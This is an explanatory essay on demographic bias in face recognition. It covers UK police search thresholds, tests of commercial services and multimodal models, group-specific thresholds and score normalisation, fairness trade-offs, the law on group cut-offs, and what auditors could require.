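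To estimate this effect, the National Physical Laboratory adjusted its results to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests it used, but 4% of the top-ranked wrong candidates with no threshold and 9% with a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69% of the arrests, 47% of the top-ranked wrong candidates with no threshold and 29% with a threshold of 0.70.

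The threshold more than doubled Black women's share of the wrong candidates, but it also left most searches with no candidates. It reduced the number of wrong candidates in both groups, but proportionally more for White men. By the same figures, in 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the database, a Black woman would be the top-ranked candidate about 40 times without a threshold and 12 times with one. For White men, the number would fall from about 470 to 38.

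The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the search pictures can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This holds in its examples, where Black women's share with a threshold fell from 37% to 9% when the laboratory switched from equal groups to the arrest figures. However, its test database had equal numbers of each group, and the real one presumably doesn't, so the exact shares shouldn't be applied to real searches.

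### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to use a setup known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects.

On the National Physical Laboratory's pictures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 would cut the false positive rate for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the share of people correctly found would fall only from 99.0% to 97.4%. But police often work with much worse pictures, and the laboratory notes that scores change with image quality, so the threshold may need adjusting for the pictures in use. With blurred CCTV, a strict threshold could remove many more correct candidates, which would help explain the forces' complaint. It would also remove wrong candidates, though, so a shorter list of suspects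 isn't by itself evidence that the police are losing useful leads.

The official *Summary* doesn't state the threshold used in operation, but it says that this setting found the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's test, that required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. If the operational threshold was also in that range, the false positive rate for Black women was probably around 10% or higher. The government described this more mildly, as a greater chance of wrongly including some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

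The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before and was disappointed that nobody had told it sooner. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that the police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

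The government defended the searches by saying that an algorithm never makes the decision. A trained user and an investigating officer must both check each possible match and look for other evidence before acting. The government also bought a replacement algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant demographic variation. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes the test of the new software. The government also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces were using these searches.

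The inspectorate's November 2026 findings weaken the defence based on human checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage, says some investigators didn't know that search results were intelligence and not evidence. Some didn't make enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

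The inspectors also said that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They found that some users had submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Better pictures would make these searches more reliable, but the laboratory found large differences between groups even when most of the pictures were good.

### Commercial services and language models

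NIST tests only algorithms that developers send in, and it doesn't test cloud services, which compare faces for customers over the internet. Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025), in *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, tested five such services: Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Luxand, Tencent and Verigram.

The method labels faces automatically because labelling them by hand is slow. It searches the web for recent pictures of named people, and each service compares the pictures found under each name. Pictures of the same person should score highly against each other and form a cluster. The software assumes the largest cluster shows the named person and combines the services' results by majority vote. It can then count how often each service misses a true match or accepts a false one.

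The team used pictures of 80 celebrities and a list of 2,755 Olympic athletes. They compared different people only within the same demographic group, as NIST does in its one-to-one tests, and found lower accuracy for Asian women in particular. To check the method, they spent about 200 hours labelling the pictures by hand, and the automatic error estimates matched those based on the hand labels.

The test could still underestimate the services' error rates. If every service fails to recognise someone in a badly lit picture, the method may discard the picture as one of somebody else. The team also kept only pictures in which every service found exactly one face. This leaves out detection failures, which were the main problem for people with dark skin at the worse travel kiosk that Cook and colleagues tested.

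Some general-purpose AI models can also compare faces. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) showed nine small, freely available models pairs of pictures and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that both showed the same person. They excluded one model from the analysis because it gave only two different scores across all the pairs.

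The study summarised accuracy with the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The best model, FaceLLM-8B, had a rate of 5.13% on one collection of faces and 29.46% on another. On the first collection, five of the eight remaining models did worst on Caucasian faces, unlike many conventional face recognisers.

These equal error rates don't show that a single threshold would treat Caucasian people worst, because each group's rate is measured at the threshold that balances the two errors for that group. The rates can therefore hide differences between groups that cause problems when they all share one threshold. The first collection also supplied about 5,000 comparisons between Caucasian people but only 670 to 800 for each of the other groups.

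A model can get a good fairness score because it is inaccurate for every group. Öztürk and colleagues calculated a Gini coefficient from each model's false match rates, with 0 meaning that every group has the same rate. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 0.059, compared with 0.092 for FaceLLM-8B, mainly because it was bad at recognising all the groups. Its equal error rate was 33.69%, not far from guessing.

### Guessing gender or age is a different task

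In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study of bias in face software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from one picture, rather than face recognition systems. They grouped the faces by skin type and gender. According to Öztürk and colleagues, the systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

A gender classifier picks a label for one face, while a recogniser compares two. A classifier might label a woman as a man in both her passport photograph and a live picture, even though a recogniser correctly matches the two. It might also correctly label two different women whom the recogniser mistakes for the same person. The *Gender Shades* error rates therefore can't be used as false match or false non-match rates. The study is good evidence that face software can work better for some groups than others, and that testers should look at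 groups defined by both skin tone and gender, such as darker-skinned women, as the British results also suggest.

Age estimation also works from a single picture, and websites and shops increasingly use it to check whether a customer is old enough. Its threshold is an age. Suppose a shop accepts anyone whose estimated age is at least 21. If the software overestimates ages by three years in one group and underestimates them by three years in another, the shop will accept 18-year-olds from the first group and turn away 23-year-olds from the second.

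NIST also tests age-estimation software. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, reports that the ranking of algorithms changes with the demographic group, image resolution, the weight given to different ages and the age threshold. A shop that sells alcohol and a website for teenagers could therefore reasonably choose different software, even if both want to treat every group fairly.

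## Setting match thresholds by group

The shop whose age-estimation software is wrong by three years in opposite directions for two groups could correct both errors with separate cut-offs. If it required an estimated age of 24 for the group whose ages the software overestimates and 18 for the other, everyone would have to be at least 21. Similarly, the owner of a face recogniser can set a stricter match threshold for groups whose members the software confuses more often. This is the closest equivalent in face recognition to a deliberately off-neutral colour balance, because the owner uses different settings to get equal results across groups.

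### A worked example

Suppose the scores in groups A and B follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Pairs of pictures of different people average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, while pairs of pictures of the same person average 6 in both groups.

| Setting | False matches, A | False matches, B | False non-matches, A | False non-matches, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 for everyone | 0.10% | 0.48% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
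| 3.09 for A, 3.59 for B | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.18% | 0.80% |
| 3.59 for everyone | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.80% | 0.80% |

With a threshold of 3.09 for both groups, group B has nearly five times as many false matches as group A. Raising B's threshold by 0.5 removes that difference, but the system then misses more than four times as many true matches in B as in A.

Whether the higher threshold is worth using depends on the application. Suppose 100,000 travellers from group B use a passport gate, and 100 of them are impostors carrying the passport of someone else in the group. The higher threshold reduces the expected number of impostors who get through from 0.48 to 0.10, but raises the number of honest travellers turned away from about 180 to about 800. In a search of a million photographs of people from group B, the same change reduces the expected number of false matches from 4,800 to 1,000, and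 can lose at most one true match if each person appears only once.

A higher threshold for group B doesn't always leave it with more missed matches than group A. If B's same-person scores averaged 6.5, the higher threshold would give B a false non-match rate of 0.18%, the same as A's. All of B's scores would be half a point too high, and the threshold would correct for that. In the original example, the software is worse at telling members of group B apart, and changing the threshold can't fix that. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the UK police algorithm, the results for Asian people looked like a uniform shift, but those for Black people didn't.

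### Separate thresholds

In *Face Recognition: Too Bias, or Not Too Bias?* (2020), Robinson, Livitz and colleagues tried separate thresholds on real photographs. They assembled Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), which has 20,000 photographs of 800 people, with 100 people in each of eight groups defined by ethnicity and sex. They scored pairs of photographs with a network whose training pictures were about 85% White. For each group, they then looked for the threshold that gave a chosen false match rate.

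With one shared threshold, the false match rate in some groups was about double the target. Setting a separate threshold for each group brought every group's rate close to the target.

Robinson and colleagues also report a gain in accuracy. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the average share of same-person pairs that the system accepted rose from 47.8% to 48.3%, with increases in all eight groups. The increases for women are puzzling. The groups of women had more false matches than intended under the shared threshold, so they needed a stricter one, which can't accept more same-person pairs. The evidence that separate thresholds equalise false matches is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy for everyone.

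Group thresholds can serve aims other than equal false match rates. For software that detects faked pictures of faces, *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes trying thresholds for each group in steps of 0.01 and choosing the set that maximizes accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy.

### Adjusting the scores instead

Subtracting 0.5 from every score in group B has exactly the same effect as raising B's threshold by 0.5. *Score normalisation* generalises this idea. For a raw score s, the new score is

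s′ = (s − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of scores between different people in the relevant group. Dividing by σ also corrects for groups whose scores are more spread out. Afterwards, one threshold serves everyone.

De Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, call a system fair if all groups have the same false match and false non-match rates at a single threshold. Under that definition, a system that adjusts scores by group could count as fair while one that adjusts thresholds by group didn't, even if both made identical decisions about every traveller.

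*Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compares nine ways of adjusting scores, using five networks and two collections of celebrity photographs. One method compares the enrolled picture, such as a passport photograph, with pictures of strangers from the same group and calculates the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of those scores. Another method needs less computation because it calculates μ and σ for each group in advance.

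For each of the two kinds of error, their fairness measure divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean across groups. It then multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root, so a score of 1 means perfect equality. When the groups were men and women, the first method improved the score for all five networks on one of the collections. For ethnicity, on the same collection, it improved the score from 4.01 to 1.36 with one network but worsened it from 1.84 to 2.16 with another. In both ethnicity cases, the overall share of true matches changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

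The side effect in the worked example also appeared in the real scores. Methods that aligned only the scores between different people narrowed the gaps in false matches but widened the gaps in missed matches. Linghu and colleagues tried methods that also used same-person scores, but the results were less consistent.

### Corrections without group labels

Several methods avoid demographic labels by having software form the groups. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization*, sort templates into clusters of similar faces and find a threshold for each cluster. They then adjust each pair's score using the difference between the cluster thresholds and the overall threshold.

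*FairCal* (Salvador, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) also uses clusters, usually 100, but fits a curve within each one that converts a score into the probability that the two pictures show the same person. If the pictures fall into different clusters, the method averages the probabilities from the two clusters' curves, giving more weight to the larger cluster.

In one test, Black people had 15 times as many false matches as white people before the correction and 1.2 times as many after it. That test allowed an overall false match rate of 5%, which is far too high for a border gate. At an overall rate of 0.1% on the BFW pictures, the groups' false match rates with an older network differed from the overall rate by an average of 0.29 percentage points. FairCal cut this difference to 0.09 points. With a better network, trained with ArcFace, FairCal cut it only from 0.12 to 0.11 points.

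Two nearly identical faces can get different corrections if they fall on opposite sides of a cluster boundary. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) replaces the clusters with a continuous formula. The simplest version uses logistic regression to estimate the probability of a match from the similarity score and the midpoint between the two templates. Another version also uses how crowded the region around the midpoint is.

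They tested this version on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which contains 24,000 pairs of pictures from four ethnic groups. With one network, results were worst for Asian faces. For this group, the chance that a same-person pair outscores a pair of strangers rose from 94.2% to 96.0%, and it did not fall for the others. The advantage over FairCal is less clear. At an overall false match rate of 0.1%, FairCal accepted slightly more true matches with one network (65.9% against 64.9%) and slightly fewer with another (71.8% against 72.4%).

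*DenseFace* (Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues, 2026) relies on crowding even more directly. It compares each face with 54,000 reference people, chosen in equal numbers from eight combinations of race and sex, and measures how tightly the 128 nearest ones are packed. Strangers in a crowded region get higher similarity scores, so a given score is weaker evidence of a match there, and the method lowers it accordingly.

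The table shows each group's false match rate on RFW as a multiple of the Caucasian rate, using one strong network and the same threshold for everyone. For comparison, Bultygov and colleagues reimplemented whichever of Linghu's two methods needs less computation.

| Method | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.66 | 4.77 | 5.44 |
| Linghu's normalisation by group | 4.03 | 2.07 | 2.70 |
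| DenseFace | 1.71 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
| DenseFace, faster version | 1.38 | 1.01 | 1.23 |

Accuracy hardly changed. The faster version estimates the crowding with a small extra network and adds less than 2% to the processing time.

These are the largest gains of any method here, but they depend heavily on the number of neighbours. With another network, the African rate was 0.03 times the Caucasian rate when the method used 10 neighbours and almost 5 times when it used 1,024. Bultygov and colleagues compared these settings on RFW, so the RFW results may overstate the gains. On a second collection, using 128 neighbours still reduced the African figure from 2.69 to 0.80, but the Asian figure only fell from 5.16 to 2.38.

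Better training could reduce the need for any correction. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) train a network to separate the most similar-looking strangers within each group, because these pairs cause the false matches at a strict threshold. They report that this improves fairness more than balancing the training data does.

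### Calibrated scores and equal error rates

Both FairCal and Brown and Russell's method aim for *calibrated* scores, meaning that among all pairs given a 90% probability of showing the same person, nine in ten do, whichever group they come from. This is a fourth meaning of the word, separate from the three kinds of calibration target.

Raw scores don't have this property. In the worked example, suppose half of all pairs show the same person. A score of 3.2 then means a 77% chance of a true match in group A but only 43% in group B. A police officer who sees the same number in both cases would trust the match in group B too much.

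Calibration fixes this, but it doesn't make the error rates equal. Suppose the system accepts every pair with a match probability of at least 50%. The raw-score threshold is then 3 in group A and 3.25 in group B. Both error rates are 0.13% in A and 0.30% in B, because B's two curves are closer together. Brown and Russell also point out that calibrated scores don't guarantee equal *precision*, the share of declared matches that are correct, because one group's accepted pairs may be mostly near-certain while another's are mostly just above the threshold.

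Calibration and equal error rates can also conflict for a deeper reason. In 2016 and 2017, two papers about predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend showed that several reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible. Alexandra Chouldechova's version follows from an identity that holds within any group:

false match rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false non-match rate)

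Here p is the *base rate*, which in face matching is the share of comparisons where both images show the same person. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision, the identity implies that they can't have both the same false match rate and the same false non-match rate, unless the system makes no false matches.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Their three conditions were that scores be calibrated within each group, that the average score for true cases be the same in every group, and that the average score for false cases also be the same in every group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

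Salvador and colleagues cite this work for their view that a face matcher can't in practice have calibration, equal false match rates and equal false non-match rates all at once. They gave up equal false non-match rates because they considered false arrests worse than missed matches. But in their RFW test, the obstacle is that the network separates faces better in some groups than in others, as in the worked example, and a better network could in principle remove this difference. Different base rates can't be the obstacle there, because about half the pairs in every group show the same person.

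The theorem applies at a passport gate but has little practical effect there. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor in one group and one in 10,000 in another, and both groups have a false match rate of 0.1% and a false non-match rate of 1%. Precision must then differ, but only slightly, since about one accepted traveller in a million is an impostor in the first group and one in ten million in the second.

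The conflict is much more serious in police searches. Suppose half of the people police search for in group A are in the database, but only a tenth of those in group B. In both groups, the software finds 90% of the people who are in the database and wrongly flags someone in 1% of searches for people who aren't. About 1% of the matches in group A are then wrong, compared with 9% in group B. To make matches equally trustworthy while still finding 90% of the people in the database, the false positive rate in group B would have to be one-ninth of the rate in group A. The share of people in each group who are in the database depends partly on whom the police have arrested before, so it can change even if the software doesn't.

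Calibrated probabilities also don't transfer from one use to another, because they depend on what share of the compared pairs match. If a pair scores 50% in a test where half the pairs match, the same evidence would give a probability of about 99.9% at a gate where 999 in 1,000 travellers are honest, and about one in a million in a search of a million photographs that contain the person once. A vendor who promises calibrated scores should therefore state the mix of matching and non-matching pairs used to calibrate them.

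### Deciding which group someone belongs to

A camera doesn't record the group of the person in front of it. For most of their results, Robinson and colleagues assumed that the ethnicity of the person in one picture was known, but they got similar results when software estimated it for both pictures. The less demanding method in Linghu's 2024 study needs only the group of the enrolled person, which an official could record at enrolment. That might work for passports, although most passports record sex and nationality, not ethnicity. It wouldn't help police who want to choose a threshold for an unknown face on blurred CCTV.

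Occasional wrong guesses about a person's group have a limited effect. If the software mistook 5% of group B for members of A in the worked example, B's false match rate would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%. But these mistakes are unlikely to be random, because the bad lighting that causes software to misjudge skin tone can also cause matching errors.

The two faces in a comparison may come from different groups. This is mostly harmless for impostors, since strangers from different groups seldom score highly. Assuming that such pairs can never match is riskier. Salvador and colleagues tested a version of their method that used true group labels and gave a pair zero probability of matching if its labels differed. The labels in their test were reliable, but if a clerk or a classifier labelled two pictures of the same woman differently, she could never match her own passport photo. Averaging the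 two groups' corrections, as FairCal does for clusters, avoids this problem.

Bultygov and colleagues tested mixed pairs by comparing all the RFW pictures with each other, which gave about 824 million pairs of strangers. At a false match rate of one in a million, their method accepted 95.3% of true matches, up from 94.7%.

People of mixed ancestry may fit neither threshold. Suppose scores between someone and strangers of similar ancestry average 0.25, halfway between groups A and B. The false match rate is 0.23% with A's threshold and 0.04% with B's. The right threshold would be 3.34. Methods that use the region around a face can handle this more easily because they don't need to place anyone in a category. The software's similarity scores don't follow racial categories closely anyway. In *DenseFace*, 55% of the nearest neighbours of Caucasian faces belonged to other groups.

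If the threshold depends on a person's own claim about their group, an impostor can lie. In the worked example, a member of group B who persuaded the system to apply A's threshold would have almost five times the usual chance of being accepted as another member of B. The system can prevent this by taking the group from the passport holder's record, which an impostor at the gate can't change. He could steal a passport from someone in group A, but his face would probably score too low to match. It would be harder to rule out an attack that used make-up or an altered photograph to move a face into a region with a more lenient correction. None of the tests described here included such an attack.

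Collecting or guessing everyone's ethnicity is also a privacy problem. *FairCal* gives this as one reason to avoid labels. *Balancing Biases and Preserving Privacy on Balanced Faces in the Wild* (2021) reports less biased results from a method that also protects demographic information.

Even with perfect labels, thresholds tuned on one-to-one comparisons can be wrong for searches. In *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021), women had almost four times as many false matches as men in one-to-one comparisons with people of the same sex. When 75% of the people in the database were men, false matches were about equally common in searches for men and for women. When 90% were men, false matches were more common in searches for men. A stricter threshold for women based on the one-to-one results would have widened that gap.

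### Making one group's service worse

Lowering A's threshold to 2.59 would also equalize the false match rates in the worked example. It would raise A's rate to 0.48%, the same as B's, without preventing any false matches in B. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Measuring only the gap between groups can't distinguish it from a real improvement.

Raising B's threshold is less obviously wrong, but it causes more honest travellers in group B to be wrongly rejected. Brown and Russell therefore count how many groups a method improves, starting with the worst-served and stopping at the first group that gains nothing. They measure improvement by how well the scores rank same-person pairs above pairs of strangers within the group. Separate thresholds improved no groups on this test and made none worse, because a threshold only sets where the ranking is cut. Moving it can trade one kind of error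 for the other but can't reduce both.

Whether the exchange harms group B depends on who suffers from each error. At a border gate, a missed match delays an honest traveller from B. In a police search for someone from B, a false match mostly harms an innocent member of B. A stricter threshold would then protect innocent people in the group, but it would also leave more crimes unsolved, including some against other members of B.

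The deepfake method offers a partial answer by aiming for the highest possible accuracy for the worst-served group. Making results worse for a better-served group does not help meet that aim. But accuracy counts false matches and false non-matches together, so someone still has to decide how many travellers it is acceptable to delay to stop one impostor.

### The law on group cut-offs

The closest legal precedent in the United States comes from job tests. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within an applicant's own racial or ethnic group, which amounted to score normalisation. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned the practice, forbidding employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or "use different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The wording covers both main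 methods, separate thresholds and normalised scores.

The ban covers only tests for selecting or referring people for jobs and promotions, so it doesn't apply to border gates, phones or police searches. A face check before an online hiring test comes closer to being covered, but the act doesn't define "employment related tests", and an employer could argue that checking who is taking the test isn't itself a test.

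Even within employment, the ban isn't absolute. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court considered an FBI fitness test that required 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women. It overturned a lower-court ruling for Jay Bauer, who had failed with 29, reasoning that different requirements can be lawful if they reflect the same level of fitness in both sexes. A defender of group thresholds could argue that thresholds of 3.09 and 3.59 likewise represent the same strength of evidence. But the court relied on physical differences between men and women, so its reasoning wouldn't easily extend to race.

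The Constitution is the larger obstacle when an American public body runs the system. Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to official racial classifications, even well-meant ones, so the government must show a compelling purpose and no workable race-neutral alternative. In 2023, the Supreme Court used this test to strike down race-conscious university admissions. A border agency that set thresholds by race would have to explain why it couldn't buy an algorithm whose accuracy varies less between groups, or use a correction that doesn't need group labels. Recent research makes that harder to argue.

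Classifications by sex face a somewhat easier test, but statistics alone may not satisfy it. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although the state had figures showing that more young men were arrested for drunk driving.

European law focuses more on guessing a person's group. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data to categorise people individually and infer their race, among other traits. Software that guessed a traveller's race from her face to choose a threshold might well fall under this ban. The prohibited traits don't include sex or age, and the act's definition of biometric categorisation excludes categorisation that is only ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons.

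The House of Lords ruled in 2004 that British immigration officers at Prague airport had unlawfully discriminated against Roma travellers by treating them with more suspicion than others. Roma travellers were statistically more likely to seek asylum, but the law protected each traveller from being judged by her group. Someone turned away at a gate because her ethnic group had a stricter threshold could make a similar complaint. The operator could reply that the threshold only gave her group the same false match rate as everyone else, but a traveller from another group with the same score would still have got through.

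Corrections without labels are probably legally safer because nobody sorts the traveller by race, but they aren't entirely free of racial categories. Bultygov and colleagues used software to guess the race and sex of their reference people to balance the set, and that balance accounts for most of the improvement.

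## Should audits set a calibration target for each group?

Group thresholds are only one of the things an auditor could demand of a face recognition system. The history of photography suggests a general argument for demands of this kind, in four steps:

1. In a picture, some things matter more than neutral accuracy. Viewers care about skin and barely notice a slightly tinted grey.
2. One neutral setting serves those things unequally, because it suits some skin better than other skin.
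3. Engineers can tune a system to the things that matter at an acceptable cost.
4. Auditors should therefore make suppliers of face recognition tune their systems for each demographic group.

### Where the argument holds and where it breaks

Television crews treated skin as more important than grey, as Harrop described, but they were serving viewers, who may prefer skin in a colour that an instrument would measure as inaccurate. A face recogniser outputs a decision, such as opening a gate or naming a suspect, which is right or wrong regardless of what anyone prefers.

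An error rate averaged over everybody is the closest thing to neutral accuracy in face recognition, but it can hide what matters if what matters is the errors within each group. For example, if one group supplies 5% of the comparisons in a test and has 20 times the false match rate of everyone else, the overall rate is still less than twice everyone else's.

The best-supported claim is that one setting works better for some people than for others, though the causes differ between cameras and face recognition. Cameras capture dark skin less well mainly because it reflects less light. A shared match threshold gives unequal false match rates mainly because of the software. In one NIST example using well-controlled portraits, an algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65.

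The comparison is weakest on the harm tuning can do. Shifting the colour balance to improve a face makes the grey card come out wrong, which harms nobody, but raising a recogniser's threshold for a group with many false matches causes more missed matches for that same group.

Photographic calibration also mostly favoured one group. Laboratories calibrated their printers using images of fair-skinned models, so their practice is poor evidence that anyone can calibrate for several groups at once. The more promising methods adjusted for one face at a time, for example by giving a darker-skinned sitter more light.

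The fourth step wouldn't follow even if the first three were sound. Those three would show that a system ought to work well for every group, but a better algorithm or a brighter lamp might achieve that with the same settings for everyone. An auditor can require the result and leave the method to the engineers. How well this works depends on whether the auditor sets capture targets, group thresholds or group error ceilings.

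### Capture targets

To audit image capture, a tester would photograph volunteers with a wide range of skin tones on the real equipment and measure how much skin detail the pictures retain, how many attempts each person needs, and how often the camera gets no usable picture. The target can be the same for everyone, even though darker faces need more light to reach it. The camera adjusts to each face, so nobody has to assign travellers to groups.

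Average brightness is risky to include in such a target because its scores fall as skin gets darker. Kabbani and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a quality measure to vary only because of skin tone. In their tests, scores for how evenly light fell across the face did not clearly differ between skin tones. A tester could combine this evenness measure with one for skin detail, and use the white of the eye to check the lighting.

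A capture target would reveal bad exposure. A good test would also reveal cameras that don't adjust for very tall or short people, which NIST lists as another cause of missed matches. A capture target would do little about false matches.

Suppliers could game a calibration target by brightening pictures in software, which raises the average brightness without restoring lost detail, or by testing in a well-lit room when the real gate faces a window. They could also reject every doubtful picture, so the tester needs to count rejections by skin tone.

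The operator pays for better lamps and cameras, but if it adds a strict quality check instead, the people whose pictures fail the check lose time.

### Group thresholds

If the rules required a separate threshold for each group, an auditor would check whether each one produces the intended false match rate. The international standard for demographic testing, ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), calls this kind of design *differential treatment*, meaning that a system acts differently depending on a person's demographic group. Its example is a system with one model for male faces and another for female faces.

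A calibration target for each group would identify groups in which photographs of different people receive similarity scores that are too high, and the system's owner could correct the problem without buying new software. But a supplier could meet the target while still selling an algorithm that distinguishes faces poorly in some groups. It could also tune the thresholds to the test photographs, or equalise the groups' error rates by making the best-served group's results worse.

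In the earlier worked example, equalising false matches left group B with more than four times group A's rate of missed matches. The correction therefore disadvantages the group that the software serves worst, and the system has to be told or infer who belongs to that group.

### Group error ceilings

The gate's owner can keep every group's false match rate under a ceiling with a single threshold, provided it is strict enough for the group with the most false matches. NIST recommends setting the threshold this way. The tester needs to know each volunteer's group, but the gate can apply the threshold without any data on the traveller's group.

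In the worked example, a threshold of 3.59 for everyone meets a 0.10% ceiling on false matches. It turns away about 620 more of every 100,000 honest travellers in each group than a threshold of 3.09 would. Because the software's weakness now inconveniences travellers in every group, the owner has more reason to replace the software.

A system could meet a ceiling on false matches by rejecting almost everyone, so an audit also needs a ceiling on false non-matches. Each group then has a range of acceptable thresholds, from the lowest that meets the false match ceiling to the highest that meets the false non-match ceiling. A single threshold works if all the groups' ranges overlap.

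The table keeps the ceiling on false matches at 0.10% and varies the other ceiling. In the first two rows, only the scores between strangers are half a point higher in group B. In the last two, group B's same-person scores are also half a point higher.

| Scores that are higher in B | False non-match ceiling | Thresholds that work for A | Thresholds that work for B | Works for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
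| Strangers only | 1% | 3.09–3.67 | 3.59–3.67 | 3.59–3.67 |
| Strangers only | 0.5% | 3.09–3.42 | None | None |
| All scores | 1% | 3.09–3.67 | 3.59–4.17 | 3.59–3.67 |
| All scores | 0.2% | 3.09–3.12 | 3.59–3.62 | None |

In the second row, separate thresholds wouldn't help because no threshold meets the ceilings for group B, so the supplier has to improve the algorithm or the pictures. The last row is the only one where separate thresholds would pass and a single one would fail. This happens when the groups' scores are shifted relative to each other and the ceilings are so tight that the algorithm barely meets them in either group.

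For a database search, the ceiling should apply to the whole search. In a hypothetical example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who isn't in the database returns a wrong person about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though the database has fewer women. To bring the women's figure below 1%, the false match rate between women would have to fall to about one in 2 million.

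The right ceiling depends on the use. Nearly everyone boarding an aircraft should be in the database, while almost nobody entering a stadium should be on its watchlist. If the stadium's system wrongly flags 0.1% of 30,000 people, about 30 bystanders will come under suspicion.

Error ceilings can catch faults in the camera, the detector or the matcher, as long as the tester runs the whole system and counts the people it failed to photograph. They don't identify the cause. Suppliers could game them by testing on pairs of strangers from different groups, who rarely match, or by using a threshold that customers don't use. They could also merge groups to hide a high error rate in one of them. In the British police test, the system would have met a 6% ceiling at a threshold of 0.80 for Black people as a whole but exceeded it for Black women.

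### Measuring the gap

The ISO/IEC standard, published in October 2024, sets out how testers must plan and report demographic tests, but it leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a difference is acceptable. The test plan must state the groups, the error rates, and the size of difference the tester wants to detect. Testers should record people's groups separately rather than infer them from the face pictures, because a distorting lens could affect both the inferred group and the match.

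The standard allows testers to express a gap between two groups as a difference or a ratio. False match rates of 1% and 3% are two percentage points apart, or differ by a factor of three. For more than two groups, one measure divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. Another is the Gini coefficient. *A Comparison of Differential Performance Metrics* (2024), a paper on recognising speakers by voice, gives the formula as

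G = n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

where n is the number of groups, xᵢ is the error rate of group i, and x̄ is the average rate. The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for having only a few groups.

Take four groups with 1, 3, 4 and 8 false matches per 100,000 comparisons. The average is 4, and the differences add up to 44 when every pair of groups counts twice, as in the formula. This gives

G = 4/3 × 44 / (2 × 16 × 4) = 0.46

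The geometric mean is 3.1, so the worst group's rate is about 2.6 times the mean. If all four rates were a hundred times higher, neither measure would change. If the three better groups' rates rose to match the worst group's, both measures would indicate perfect equality. One group exceeds a ceiling of 5 per 100,000 in the original system, and all four would exceed it after that rise.

Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, give the extreme case of a system that declares every pair of faces a match. Its false match rate is 100% for everyone, so it counts as perfectly fair.

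Other measures also have faults. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel's Fairness Discrepancy Rate takes the largest gaps between groups in false match and missed match rates, weights them, and subtracts them from 1. False match rates are usually so low that even huge ratios between groups barely change the score. If one group's false match rate is one in 100,000 and another's is one in 1,000, the score is still 0.9995 with equal weights and no gap in missed matches. NIST's Inequity Rate uses ratios instead, but it is undefined if a group has no errors. Howard, Laird and colleagues tested both measures on 126 algorithms in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022), then proposed one based on the Gini coefficient.

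The ISO/IEC standard's measures apply to each kind of error separately, and scores that combine different measures appear only in an informative annex. NIST describes the Gini coefficient and the ratio to the geometric mean as mandatory, which is compatible with what Öztürk and colleagues write, that the standard doesn't prescribe a single fairness score.

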